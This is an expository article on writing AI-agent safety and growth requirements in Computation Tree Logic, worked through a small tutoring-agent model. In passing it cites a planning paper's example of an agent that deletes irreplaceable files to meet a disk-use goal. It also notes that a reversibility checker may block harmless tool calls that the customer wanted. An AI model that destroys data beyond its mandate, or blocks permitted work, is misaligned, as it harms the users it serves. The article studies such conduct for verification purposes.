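# Writing AI safety requirements in Computation Tree Logic: what "always" and "eventually" can guarantee

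## What CTL says about possible futures

Computation Tree Logic (CTL) is a formal language for describing how a system can develop over time. It can express that something holds in every possible future of the system, or that at least one future of a certain kind exists. Computer scientists devised CTL around 1980 for programs whose parts run at the same time. Engineers use it with a model checker, a program that decides whether a CTL statement is true of a finite model of the system. They can also use CTL for an AI agent if they can describe the agent and its surroundings as a finite set of situations with possible steps between them.

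Suppose a developer requires that an agent working with a person never cause irreparable harm and eventually foster that person's growth. Testing gives only partial evidence for either requirement, because a test is a single run that somebody stops after a while, whereas "never" and "eventually" are claims about all possible runs, including what would happen after a test stops. Model checking replaces sampling with what Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, in *Turing Lecture*, call "an intelligent exhaustive search of the state space". The search covers a model of the agent rather than the agent itself, so the developer has to build that model first.

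### States, steps and paths

The models that CTL formulas describe are transition systems. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1986), in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, define one by three items:

- a finite set S of states;
- a relation → between states, where s → t means that the system can step from s to t;
- a labelling L, which assigns to each state the set of basic facts that are true in it.

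The basic facts are atomic propositions. An atomic proposition is a word, such as "harm", that has no inner structure and is either true or false in each state. The transition relation → must be total, which means every state has at least one next state.

A small example will serve throughout. A tutoring agent helps a learner with exercises, and the transition system has five states.

| State | Situation | Possible next states | Facts true there |
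|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The learner faces an exercise | Hint, Answer | none |
| Hint | The agent gives a hint | Able, Confused | none |
| Answer | The agent does the exercise itself | Start | none |
| Confused | The hint has confused the learner | Start | harm |
| Able | The learner can do the exercises alone | Able | able |

People filled in the last column before any checking began. They decided that confusion counts as harm and that an exercise completed by the agent does not, but a model checker would also accept the opposite decision.

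A path is an endless sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … in which each state can step to the next, and it represents one complete future. One path of the tutoring model begins Start, Hint, Able and then repeats Able forever, while another alternates between Start and Answer. Paths have to be endless because words like "always" refer to an unlimited future. A system that halts can also be represented this way. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turn a terminating execution into an infinite sequence by repeating its final state. The tutoring model does the same for a learner who has nothing left to learn, using the step from Able to itself.

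If one starts at a state and draws every possible step, then every possible step from each of the results, and so on, the drawing is a tree whose branches are the paths. This is the computation tree from which the logic has its name. For the tutoring model the top of the tree looks like this:

```
Start
├── Hint
│   ├── Able ── Able ── Able ── …
│   └── Confused ── Start ── …
└── Answer ── Start
              ├── Hint ── …
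              └── Answer ── …
```

*Computation Tree Logic* (Clouston, 2025) attributes branching in the tree to interaction with users and the environment, randomness, and parallel operations whose order nobody can predict. In the tutoring model, Start branches because the agent can choose between a hint and an answer, and Hint branches because learners react differently to hints. CTL has no symbol for who or what makes the choice. It also has no symbol for likelihood, so it treats a branch that the system takes once in a million runs the same as one it takes every day.

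Even this tree soon has too many runs to test them all. From Start there are 4 different runs of three steps, 36 of ten steps and 615 of twenty. Six of the 36 ten-step runs never pass through Confused, and a tester who saw only those six would report that the tutor is harmless.

### The formulas and their meaning

The grammar of CTL fits on two lines. Jackson (2023), in *CTL*, gives it in this form:

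```
φ, ψ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | φ ∨ ψ | φ ⇒ ψ | AX φ | EX φ | AF φ | EF φ
         | AG φ | EG φ | A[φ U ψ] | E[φ U ψ]
```

The vertical bars separate the permitted forms. A formula is an atomic proposition p or is built from shorter formulas φ and ψ in one of the other forms. The signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and ⇒ are the usual "not", "and", "or" and "if … then".

CTL's temporal operators are pairs of letters. The first letter is a path quantifier, either A ("on all paths") or E ("there exists a path"). The second describes what happens along a path: X for the next state, F for some state now or in the future, G for every state from now on (globally), and U for "until". Clouston uses the simplest case, X, to explain why the letters come only in pairs. When a state has several possible successors, "φ holds next" could mean in all of them or in at least one, so CTL has AX and EX but no X by itself.

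The notation s ⊨ φ means that formula φ holds at state s. An atomic proposition p holds at s exactly when p is in L(s), the labelling of s. The logical connectives have their usual meanings, so s ⊨ ¬φ exactly when φ does not hold at s. In the clauses below for the temporal operators, from AG onwards, "path" means a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … with s₀ = s.

| Formula | It holds at s exactly when | In plain words |
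|---|---|---|
| AX φ | t ⊨ φ for every t with s → t | φ holds in every possible next state |
| EX φ | t ⊨ φ for some t with s → t | φ holds in at least one possible next state |
| AG φ | for every path and every i ≥ 0, sᵢ ⊨ φ | φ holds in every state of every future |
| EG φ | for some path, sᵢ ⊨ φ for every i ≥ 0 | in at least one future φ holds all the way |
| AF φ | for every path there is an i ≥ 0 with sᵢ ⊨ φ | every future reaches a state where φ holds |
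| EF φ | for some path there is an i ≥ 0 with sᵢ ⊨ φ | at least one future reaches a state where φ holds |
| A[φ U ψ] | for every path there is an i ≥ 0 with sᵢ ⊨ ψ, and sⱼ ⊨ φ for all j < i | every future reaches a state where ψ holds, and φ holds in every state before it |
| E[φ U ψ] | for some path there is an i ≥ 0 with sᵢ ⊨ ψ, and sⱼ ⊨ φ for all j < i | at least one future reaches a state where ψ holds, and φ holds in every state before it |

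The counting starts at i = 0, the present state, so the future includes the present, and AF able is true at Able whatever happens next. In ordinary English, "eventually" usually suggests something still to come, and a reader who assumes that meaning will misread some formulas.

The first two rows of the table have different truth values at Hint. The next state may be Able or Confused, so EX able is true and AX able is false, but AX (able ∨ harm) is true.

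Some operators in the list are redundant. In their joint paper, Clarke, Emerson and Sistla take only AX, EX and the two untils as basic and define the rest as abbreviations. AF φ is A[true U φ], since "true" holds in every state along the way, and EF φ is E[true U φ]. AG φ is ¬EF ¬φ, because φ holds everywhere in every future exactly when no future reaches a state where φ fails. Similarly, EG φ is ¬AF ¬φ. These equivalences help when a formula is hard to read. For example, "AG ¬harm" and "¬EF harm" are the same requirement, but many people find the second easier to check against their intention.

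Until is the hardest of the operators to use correctly, because A[φ U ψ] can fail in two ways. Either φ fails on some path before ψ has held, or ψ never holds on some path. For example, A[¬harm U able] means "the learner becomes able, and no harm comes before that". It is false at Start, because a path can begin Start, Hint, Confused. E[¬harm U able] is true at Start, because the learner becomes able on the path Start, Hint, Able, Able, … and no harm comes before that.

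Formulas can also be nested. "Once the learner is able, it stays able" is written AG (able ⇒ AG able), which is true at Start because Able's only next state is itself. AG (able ⇒ G able) is not a CTL formula because the inner G has no A of its own.

### Following the paths

Two formulas show how to settle a claim about infinitely many futures by hand. The first, AG ¬harm, is true at Start if every state on every path from Start is free of harm. The path that alternates between Start and Answer is free of harm, and so is Start, Hint, Able, Able, …. But on any path that begins Start, Hint, Confused, the third state has "harm" among its facts, so AG ¬harm is false at Start. A model checker would usually return such a path as a counterexample.

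A CTL formula is true or false at a particular state, not in the model as a whole. AG ¬harm is true at Able because the only path from there stays at Able forever. Saying that a system satisfies a formula normally means that the formula holds at the system's initial state.

A single path that reaches a bad state disproves an AG formula, but checking paths one by one can't prove it when there are infinitely many. A proof has to check every reachable state instead, which is possible because the number of states is finite. Suppose the designers found hints that never confuse anyone and removed the step from Hint to Confused. There would still be infinitely many paths from Start, but they could visit only Start, Hint, Answer and Able. None of these states is labelled "harm", so AG ¬harm would now be true. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) likewise defines a condition as invariant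 if it holds in every state the system can reach.

The second formula, EF able, means "the learner can become able" and is also evaluated at Start. It is true because it needs only one suitable path, and one begins Start, Hint, Able. Refuting it would have required showing that no path reaches Able, which again means checking all the reachable states. The reverse holds for A, where one path can refute a formula but proving it requires the full check.

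EF able is also a much weaker claim than its English rendering may suggest. It would remain true if the agent gave a hint once in ten thousand exercises, as long as the model contained that step, so it does not imply that any particular learner becomes able or that the agent tends to give hints. EG ¬harm is similarly true at Start because at least one harmless future exists, such as the one in which the agent does every exercise itself.

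### Origins, and the difference from linear temporal logic

Pnueli's 1977 paper brought temporal logic to the study of programs. He reduced correctness to two notions, invariance and eventuality, and took the operators F and G from tense logic, the branch of philosophical logic that deals with past and future. His typical example was an operating system, which should never halt and must eventually grant every request to be correct. Adding the operators X and U to his logic gave what is now called linear temporal logic (LTL). In 1981 Clarke and Emerson presented the branching-time logic CTL in *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*, along with an algorithm for checking finite programs against CTL formulas. They had already programmed the algorithm on a DEC 11/70 computer at Harvard. Emerson and Halpern (1985), in *Decision Procedures and Expressiveness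 in the Temporal Logic of Branching Time*, describe CTL as an earlier branching-time logic, UB, with an until operator added. The 1981 paper was mainly about constructing concurrent programs automatically from specifications, and the *In Memoriam* for Emerson from CAV, a conference series on computer-aided verification, calls it almost an accident that the term "model checking" first appeared there. Queille and Sifakis independently developed essentially the same method in France, with a slightly weaker logic. By 1986 Clarke, Emerson and Sistla could check state machines with several hundred states in seconds.

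An LTL formula is true or false of a single path, and a system satisfies it when all of the system's paths do, so LTL cannot state that a possible future exists in which something happens. A CTL formula is true or false of a state, and each temporal operator in it applies to either "all" or "some" of the paths from a state. CTL can combine "all" and "some" in ways that no LTL formula can express, although LTL can also express some properties that CTL cannot.

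### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, as in "never cause harm", and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, as in "eventually foster growth". Lamport (1977) gave these two classes their names in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*.

The standard examples come from programs that share a resource. In a model used by Clarke and colleagues, each of two processes is in a noncritical, trying or critical region of its code, and the two must not be in their critical regions together. If C₁ and C₂ mean "process 1 (or 2) is in its critical region" and T₁ means "process 1 is trying to enter", the safety requirement is AG ¬(C₁ ∧ C₂). A solution in which neither process ever enters would satisfy this requirement, just as an agent that does nothing satisfies many safety requirements. The liveness requirement AG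 (T₁ ⇒ AF C₁) excludes that solution by requiring that whenever process 1 tries to enter, it eventually does in every possible future.

Alpern and Schneider defined the two classes precisely. They treat a property as the set of infinite state sequences that meet the requirement. A property P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a sequence in P, so there is an identifiable point at which the bad thing has happened. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued into a sequence in P, so the good thing can still happen regardless of what has happened so far.

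These definitions determine what testing the tutor can show. A tester who sees the run Start, Hint, Confused knows that "no harm, ever" has failed on that path and can stop. The requirement "the learner eventually becomes able" is different. If the agent has done a thousand exercises itself, it has produced a run of two thousand steps without "able", but it still hasn't broken the requirement, because Hint and Able might come next. Only an entire endless path could break it, and nobody can observe one. A failed test can therefore refute a safety property but not a liveness property, and no number of passed tests can prove either.

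Some requirements combine safety and liveness. "No harm until the learner is able" has a safety part, that no harm comes before the learner is able, and a liveness part, that the learner eventually becomes able. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of sequences is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A designer can therefore split a mixed requirement and treat the two parts separately, which is often worth doing because proofs of safety and proofs of liveness need different techniques.

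Definitions of safety and liveness for single sequences do not fit CTL perfectly, because CTL formulas concern whole trees. Manolios and Trefler (2003), in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, distinguish universal and existential versions of each class. A universally safe property, such as AG ¬harm, guarantees that nothing bad happens in any computation, while an existentially safe one, such as EG ¬harm, guarantees at least one computation in which nothing bad happens. A report that an agent "satisfies a safety property" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the formula. Testing also works differently for formulas with E, since one observed run that reaches Able confirms EF able, but no observed run can refute it.

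Alpern and Schneider call the bad thing in a safety property "irremediable". Once it happens, the requirement stays violated even if the learner recovers. In the tutoring model, Confused leads straight back to Start, from which the learner can still reach Able, but any path that contains Confused has violated "no harm, ever". AG ¬harm therefore forbids every harm, repaired or not, and is stricter than the requirement "never cause harm that cannot be repaired".

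## Writing "never cause harm that cannot be repaired"

AG ¬harm forbids all harm, even a moment of confusion, so a developer who wants to rule out only irreparable harm needs another formula. The phrase "cannot be repaired" is ambiguous, and there are at least four ways to write the requirement in CTL.

| Formula | What it requires | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| AG ¬harm | Harm never occurs | No harm at all |
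| AG ¬irreparable | No state labelled "irreparable" occurs | Any harm that people have not labelled irreparable |
| AG AF ¬harm | Harm always comes to an end | Harm of any length, as long as it ends |
| AG EF ¬harm | Harm can always come to an end | Even endless harm, as long as a way out stays open |

All four concern harm that occurs, whoever causes it.

AG ¬irreparable looks closest to the English sentence, but it relies entirely on the irreparable states being labelled correctly. "Irreparable" is an atomic proposition with no connection to "harm" or to the steps of the model. AG ¬irreparable is true in the tutoring model because no state carries that label. If a developer added a state from which the learner never recovers but forgot to label it, the formula would still be true. The label is useful when people know of permanent damage that the model does not represent, such as the loss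 of a file that has no backup. If the model does contain the steps by which harm ends, it is safer to define "irreparable" in terms of those steps.

### From a definition to a formula

Suppose that harm is irreparable at a state when there is harm in that state and in every state of every future from there. CTL already has a formula for this, AG harm. The requirement is that the system never reaches a state where AG harm holds, which is AG ¬AG harm. The equivalence of AG φ and ¬EF ¬φ then simplifies it:

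```
AG ¬(AG harm)  =  AG ¬(¬EF ¬harm)  =  AG EF ¬harm
```

"Never reach irreparable harm" and "from every reachable state, some path leads to a harmless state" are therefore the same requirement.

Some people will find AG (harm ⇒ EF ¬harm) easier to read. It means that whenever there is harm, repair is possible. It is equivalent to AG EF ¬harm because the future includes the present, so EF ¬harm is already true in any state without harm. The outer AG is necessary for the same reason, since EF ¬harm alone is true in a harmless initial state whatever happens later.

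The same derivation gives AG AF ¬harm under a stricter definition, which counts harm as irreparable if it might last forever. The formula for such harm is EG harm, which says that harm continues forever along at least one path. Since EG harm is equivalent to ¬AF ¬harm, the requirement AG ¬EG harm becomes AG AF ¬harm. The two formulas therefore differ in whether "irreparable" means that harm must last forever or only that it may.

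AG ¬harm implies AG AF ¬harm, which implies AG EF ¬harm. If no state is harmful, every path starts at a harmless state. If every path from a state reaches a harmless state, then some path does, because each state has at least one next state and so at least one path starts there. Neither implication holds in reverse, as the tutoring model and two variants of it show.

### The tutoring model and two variants

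In the original model, Confused leads only to Start, so harm always ends after one step. Both AG AF ¬harm and AG EF ¬harm are true at Start.

In the lingering variant, Confused can also step to itself, so a learner may stay confused for any length of time. AG EF ¬harm is still true, because the learner can always step from Confused to Start. AG AF ¬harm is false, because the learner stays confused forever on the path Start, Hint, Confused, Confused, …. The lecture slides *Formal Specification* (Tripakis, 2019) use a system of the same shape to illustrate the property "it is possible to recover from any fault". That system has a normal state and a fault state, and it satisfies the property even though one of its paths never leaves the fault state.

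In the Quit variant, Confused can step to Start or to a new state called Quit, in which the learner has given up for good. Quit is labelled "harm" and leads only to itself. AG AF ¬harm and AG EF ¬harm are now both false, because the path Start, Hint, Confused, Quit reaches a state where AG harm holds. Confusion can still be repaired in this variant, since EF ¬harm is true at Confused.

| Formula at Start | Original model | Lingering variant | Quit variant |
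|---|---|---|---|
| AG ¬harm | false | false | false |
| AG ¬irreparable | true | true | true until someone labels Quit "irreparable" |
| AG AF ¬harm | true | false | false |
| AG EF ¬harm | true | true | false |

Repair in these formulas means reaching a harmless state, which need not be the state the system was in before. Tripakis also gives a stronger formula, AG EF init, which requires that the system can return to its initial state from any reachable state. The original tutoring model violates it, because a learner who has reached Able never returns to Start. A developer who equated "repairable" with "reversible" would therefore have ruled out the learner's progress as well as the harm.

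### Why linear temporal logic cannot express it

Three of the four readings translate directly into LTL. AG ¬harm becomes G ¬harm, AG ¬irreparable becomes G ¬irreparable, and AG AF ¬harm becomes G F ¬harm ("harmless infinitely often"). The fourth, AG EF ¬harm, provably has no LTL equivalent.

A system satisfies an LTL formula when the formula is true of every path. Removing steps from the system can't make a satisfied formula false, as long as every state still has a next state, because every remaining path was already a path of the old system.

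Removing the step from Confused to Start in the lingering variant still leaves a proper transition system, because Confused has itself as a next state. AG EF ¬harm was true before the removal but is false afterwards, since a confused learner can no longer leave that state. An equivalent LTL formula would also have been true before the removal, but it would have remained true afterwards, so no LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF ¬harm.

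In lecture slides that credit the argument to a textbook by Huth and Ryan, Mike Gordon proves the same result with only two states. In his larger model, a state without the property P can loop back to itself or move to a state with P. In his smaller model, it can only loop back to itself. "Can always reach a state satisfying P" is true of the larger model and false of the smaller one, although every path in the smaller model is also a path in the larger.

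Developers often make an agent safer by removing some of its options. This does not break an LTL requirement that already holds, but it can break AG EF ¬harm, because the removed option may be the only repair. For example, if a tutor is no longer allowed to return a confused learner to the start of an exercise, the confusion can become permanent. Developers therefore need to check the formula again after each restriction. Using a simplified model with extra steps is also risky, because those steps may include repairs that the real system lacks.

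Many requirements on agents do not need this extra expressive power. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a system for checking language-model agents' plans against CTL formulas, acknowledges that a linear logic would have been enough for its own examples. The choice of logic does matter for some requirements, such as one that repair stay possible.

### What AG EF ¬harm lets through

AG EF ¬harm requires only that a repair always be possible, even if nobody will carry it out. The easiest way to make the Quit variant pass is to add a step from Quit back to Start, on the grounds that a teacher could in principle persuade the learner to return. The formula is then true even if no teacher ever tries. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2015) describes EF φ as an instance of a planning problem, which is true if there is an executable sequence of actions after which φ holds. One of its examples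 is a warehouse in which it is always possible to ship out any item in stock. This would be true even if the staff could ship items but never did. CTL also does not record who performs the repair, so it may depend on the agent, the learner or a stranger.

AG AF ¬harm closes this gap but is often too strict, since it fails if the model contains even one path, however odd, on which repair never comes. Engineers commonly add a fairness constraint, which assumes such paths away. In *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018) discuss a system that incurs a cost and should later reap a benefit, but can get stuck in a loop between the two. They rule out the paths that stay in the loop forever. In the lingering variant, the corresponding assumption is that the learner does not forever skip the step from Confused to Start, which makes AG AF ¬harm true.

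For finite models, a strong enough assumption of this kind removes the difference between the two formulas. Suppose we count only paths that take a step infinitely often whenever they have infinitely many chances to take it. Suppose also that AG EF ¬harm is true, but one of these paths stays in harmful states forever from some point on. Because there are finitely many states, the path visits some of them infinitely often, so it must take every step out of them infinitely often. The same applies to each state it reaches this way. The path therefore keeps visiting every state reachable from them, including the harmless state that EF ¬harm guarantees, which is a contradiction. So if repair is always possible, it eventually happens on every path we count.

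But the result depends on the assumption. Van Glabbeek and Höfner call it a conditional guarantee and say that it guarantees nothing when the system does not behave fairly. Their assumption is plausible for a scheduler programmed to serve every queue, but much less plausible for a confused learner, which may not recover.

Even where AG AF ¬harm is true without any such assumption, it permits endless cycles of harm and repair. On the path that repeats Start, Hint, Confused forever, the learner is confused at every third state and recovers each time. Gordon reads AG AF p as "p holds infinitely often along every path", which allows harm to occur infinitely often too. The natural remedy is to require that harm eventually stops for good on every path. LTL expresses this as F G ¬harm, but Tripakis states a theorem that no CTL formula is equivalent to F G p. The nearest candidate, AF AG ¬harm, is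 stronger because it requires every path to reach a state from which harm is no longer possible. It therefore rules out a tutor that could still confuse the learner but never does so again.

A weaker remedy can be written in CTL. The formula AG EF AG ¬harm requires that the system can always reach a state from which harm never occurs. It is true in the original tutoring model, because Able is reachable from every state and no harm follows it. If hints could only confuse learners and never led to Able, AG AF ¬harm would still be true, but AG EF AG ¬harm would be false. This formula again guarantees only a possibility, so it rules out models in which the agent cannot leave the cycle, but not those in which it can leave and never does.

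Neither AF nor EF sets a deadline. A system can satisfy AG AF ¬harm even if ten thousand harmful steps pass before a harmless one. Gordon shows how to express time limits by nesting AX, and the same method can limit how long repair takes. For example, AG (harm ⇒ AX (¬harm ∨ AX ¬harm)) requires that harm end within two steps. A tester can show that a system violates this requirement by finding a finite run with three harmful states in a row.

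A single run can neither prove nor disprove AG EF ¬harm. A run that ends in a hundred confused steps does not disprove it, because a way out may have been available at each step. A run in which the learner recovers shows that repair was possible at that point, but not what would have happened if the learner had reacted differently to a different hint. In *If At First You Don't Succeed*, Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb (2023) study monitors, programs that watch a system while it runs. They note that a monitor that observes one run can detect violations of "always" but never confirm it, that it can do neither for "infinitely often", and that the limits are tighter still for branching-time properties.

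Observing several runs helps with some of those properties. Achilleos and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a server which can receive a query cannot also close the connection at the same point. Two runs refute it, one that begins by receiving and one that begins by closing. Observed runs cannot refute AG EF ¬harm in this way, because a refutation would have to show that no run from some reachable state leads to a repair. Confirming it by observation would require seeing a repair from every reachable state, which would take a complete list of the states and a way to recognise each one. Achilleos and colleagues point out that two runs with identical beginnings may have arrived in different states, so an observer who sees only events cannot be sure which state a repair started from.

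Finally, an agent can satisfy all of these formulas by never attempting anything, but only if nobody else in the model causes harm. Without the step from Start to Hint, the tutor does every exercise itself, nobody is ever confused, and every formula in the table is true in all three models, but the learner learns nothing. AG ¬harm encourages designers to choose inaction more than the other formulas do, especially when people apply the word "harm" broadly. *Vindicating the Three Laws of Robotics* (Tait, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives an extreme case. If "harm" has no definition, annoyance may count as psychological distress, and a robot may never act because any action might annoy someone.

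### Earlier and later versions of the idea

Research on planning has drawn a similar distinction between forbidding damage and requiring its repair. *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives the example of a software agent that has to reduce disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. It defines two constraints on such an agent's plans. Let W₀ describe the world when the agent receives its command, Wⱼ the world after the j-th of its n actions, and G the user's goal. Let C be a condition such as "f is on tape or still exists as a file", and Cθ the same condition for one particular file.

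```
dont-disturb(C):  if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ for every j from 1 to n
restore(C):       if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ, or else G ⊨ ¬Cθ
```

Under dont-disturb, no action may make the condition false for a file if it was true at the start. Under restore, the condition may become false during the plan but must be true again at the end, unless the goal requires otherwise. An agent that decompresses a file to search it and then compresses it again satisfies restore but violates dont-disturb.

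Both constraints have close counterparts in CTL. Let c stand for "the condition holds for this file", and let the last state of a plan repeat forever, as with programs that halt. Then dont-disturb is c ⇒ AG c, evaluated at the initial state. Restore, apart from its exception for the goal, is c ⇒ AG AF c, because c keeps recurring on such a path exactly when it holds in the final state. Restore is therefore a form of "repair always comes", and the plan must include compressing the file again, not just leave the agent able to do so. Tait describes Weld and Etzioni's work as a safety invariant over time, which fits dont-disturb but not restore.

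Weld and Etzioni measure damage against the initial state, whereas AG ¬harm is absolute. If one of the files is already missing when the agent starts, its absence does not violate dont-disturb, but it makes AG ¬harm false before the agent has done anything. The relative definition also guarantees that any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, since an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all.

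Their constraints also have an order of priority, which a CTL formula lacks. Dont-disturb overrides the user's goal, and the goal overrides restore. When an action threatens a dont-disturb constraint, the planner looks for a way to remove the threat, such as copying the file to tape before deleting it, and refuses the action if it finds none. For restore, it first plans for the goal, ignoring tidiness, then adds clean-up actions and abandons any that prove impossible. This can leave a mess that a different plan would have avoided. Weld and Etzioni argue that clean-up is often easy because most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible, but they concede that some changes "cannot be restored". They also assume that actions have predictable effects and that the agent is the only cause of change. Neither assumption holds for a tutor whose hints may help or confuse.

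*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for language-model agents that comes closer to "repair stays possible". Before the agent makes a tool call that would change data, such as a booking, a program uses a hand-written catalogue to look for a sequence of calls that would undo the change. Each undoing step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse can score up to 1, a remedy with a loss such as a cancellation fee scores less, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The sequence gets the lowest score among its steps, and the program blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

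This is a much weaker check than proving AG EF ¬harm. The program judges one call at a time against people's annotations and does not search the states that might follow. Kang and colleagues call the undoing sequence a hypothesis, "not proof that recovery will succeed". The zero scores for irreversible effects are labels that people assigned beforehand, so they share the weakness of AG ¬irreparable. Because the program scores reversibility rather than harm, it may also block a harmless booking that the customer wanted.

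Kang and colleagues tested it with six language models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. The average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks, but gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the retail tasks. Reward does not directly measure prevented harm, so these figures are better evidence of how blocking calls affected task performance than of how much irreparable harm it prevented.

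## Writing "eventually foster a partner's growth"

The requirement "eventually foster the learner's growth" is meant to rule out a tutor that satisfies the harm formulas by doing every exercise itself. In the tutoring model, growth is represented by the label "able", which holds in states where the learner can do the exercises alone. The obvious formula is AF able, which means that every future reaches such a state.

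AF able is false at Start because the learner never becomes able on the path that alternates between Start and Answer, where the agent keeps doing the exercises. Removing Answer would not make the formula true, because the learner also never becomes able on the path that repeats Start, Hint, Confused. AF able holds only at Able. It fails even at Hint, one step from Able, because the learner may become confused, return to Start and then repeat either loop forever.

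EF able, by contrast, is true in all five states, so AG EF able is true at Start. Whatever has happened so far, the learner can still become able. This is a sensible minimum to require of an agent, because an agent that permanently prevented someone's growth would violate it. But "eventually foster" means more than keeping growth possible. A developer who wants AF able has to either assume that the two loops do not go on forever or change the tutor.

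### Assuming the loops away

A fairness constraint leaves all the states and steps in the model but changes the path quantifiers. A now means "on all fair paths", the paths that the constraint does not exclude, and E means "on some fair path". Two constraints together make AF able true in the tutoring model:

- Tutor constraint: if a path returns to Start infinitely often, the agent gives infinitely many hints.
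- Learner constraint: a learner who receives infinitely many hints becomes able after one of them.

Suppose a fair path never reaches Able. It must return to Start infinitely often, because Answer and Confused lead only to Start, and Hint leads only to Able or Confused. By the tutor constraint, the path contains infinitely many hints. By the learner constraint, one of those hints leads to Able, which contradicts the assumption, so every fair path reaches Able.

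Neither constraint is enough by itself. The path that repeats Start, Hint, Confused satisfies the tutor constraint. The path that alternates between Start and Answer satisfies the learner constraint, because a learner who gets no hints can't violate an assumption about hints.

The simplest fairness constraints restrict the analysis to paths that visit a given set of states infinitely often. They do not help here. The path that repeats Start, Answer, Start, Hint, Confused visits every state except Able infinitely often, so the only set that excludes it is the one containing Able alone. Using that set assumes that the learner becomes able, which is what the developer wanted to prove. The learner constraint above is less circular because it is conditional, but it still assumes much of the conclusion.

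A model checker assumes both constraints without proving them. The developer can guarantee the tutor constraint by programming the agent to give a hint after at most two answers in a row. The model then needs a few more states to count the answers, and it no longer contains the loop between Start and Answer. No program can guarantee the learner constraint, and there is some evidence that the tutor's own behaviour can make it less plausible. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 participants, in which AI help improved short-term performance, but people then did worse without it and were more likely to give up. If the same happens in tutoring, a learner who has watched the agent do a thousand exercises may not try as hard after the next hint as a new learner would. The tutoring model can't represent this difference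 because it has a single Start state for both learners.

A careless constraint can also exclude every path. For example, no path visits both Answer and Able infinitely often, because nothing leads out of Able. If a developer counts only paths that do, no fair paths remain and every formula that begins with A is true, including both AF able and AG ¬able. A developer can catch this mistake by checking EG true, which holds only at states where at least one fair path starts.

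Probabilities are another way to deal with the loops. If a learner has the same positive chance of success after each of infinitely many hints, the learner becomes able with probability 1. This guarantee then depends on the assumed probabilities.

### Redesigning the tutor

The alternative is to remove the loops from the model. In the redesigned tutor, the agent no longer has the option of doing the exercise itself, so Start leads only to Hint. If the hint fails, the agent explains the exercise until the learner can do it, so Confused leads only to Able. Two paths from Start remain:

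```
Start ── Hint ── Able ── Able ── …
Start ── Hint ── Confused ── Able ── Able ── …
```

AF able ("growth always comes") is now true without any fairness constraint, and growth comes within three steps. AG EF ¬harm ("repair stays possible") is also true, so this model satisfies these versions of the developer's two requirements.

The proof depends on the model's steps being accurate, and one of the changes is a claim about learners. The developer can remove Answer by changing the software, but deleting the step from Confused to Start doesn't make explanations succeed. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a similar design with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee. After a mistake, an AI tutor guided some students step by step, while the others saw only a worked solution. Students with the AI tutor were more likely to get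 the next attempt right. This is a good reason to include a step from Confused to Able, but not to remove every other step from Confused.

Still, the redesign makes the assumption easier to test. A single learner who remains confused after the explanation shows that the redesigned model is wrong, whereas nobody can observe whether a learner would become able after infinitely many hints.

### What AF able leaves open

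Even when AF able is true, it guarantees less than most people would expect from "foster growth". If the learner is able at the start, the formula is already true and the agent does not need to do anything.

The formula also sets no deadline, but in a finite model without fairness constraints, its truth implies one. Suppose k states of the model lack the label "able". A path that passes through more than k states without reaching an able one must visit some state twice. The system could then repeat the stretch between the two visits forever, and AF able would be false. So if AF able is true, the learner becomes able after at most k steps. The redesigned tutor has three states without the label, so its limit is three steps. The argument fails under fairness constraints, which can rule out repeating a loop forever but still allow any finite number of repeats. In the original model with both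 constraints, AF able is true even though the tutor may do any number of exercises before it gives its first hint.

A developer who cares about the deadline can nest AX, as in the time limit on repair:

```
able ∨ AX (able ∨ AX (able ∨ AX able))
```

This means "able within three steps", and unlike AF able, it can be refuted by a finite run. But somebody has to choose the number of steps. A step doesn't represent a fixed amount of time, and if the limit is set for the average learner, the requirement fails when the model includes a slower one.

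A single moment of ability also satisfies AF able. In the models so far this makes no difference, because Able leads only to itself. But learners forget, so suppose that in a forgetting variant of the redesigned tutor, Able can also step back to Start. Two stronger formulas now give different results. AF AG able requires that every path reach a state from which the learner stays able in every future. AG AF able requires that ability always return, however often the learner loses it.

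| Formula at Start | Original tutor | Redesigned tutor | Redesigned tutor, forgetting variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF able | true | true | true |
| AF able | false | true | true |
| Able within three steps | false | true | true |
| AF AG able | false | true | false |
| AG AF able | false | true | true |
| A[¬harm U able] | false | false | false |

AF AG able is the closest to what people usually mean by growth, but it is too strict in the same way as AF AG ¬harm. For example, it is false for a learner who can forget the material only once and then relearns it for good. On every path, this learner is able from some point on, which is F G able in linear temporal logic. But on the path where the learner never forgets, forgetting remains possible at every step, so no state on that path satisfies AG able.

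AG AF able avoids this problem but allows an endless cycle of learning and forgetting. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, retells a story about the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, who praised his daughter for sweeping up crumbs. She then emptied the dustpan onto the floor so she could sweep them up again. AG AF able does not reward such a cycle, but a tutor can satisfy the formula even if learners forget everything between lessons and have to keep coming back.

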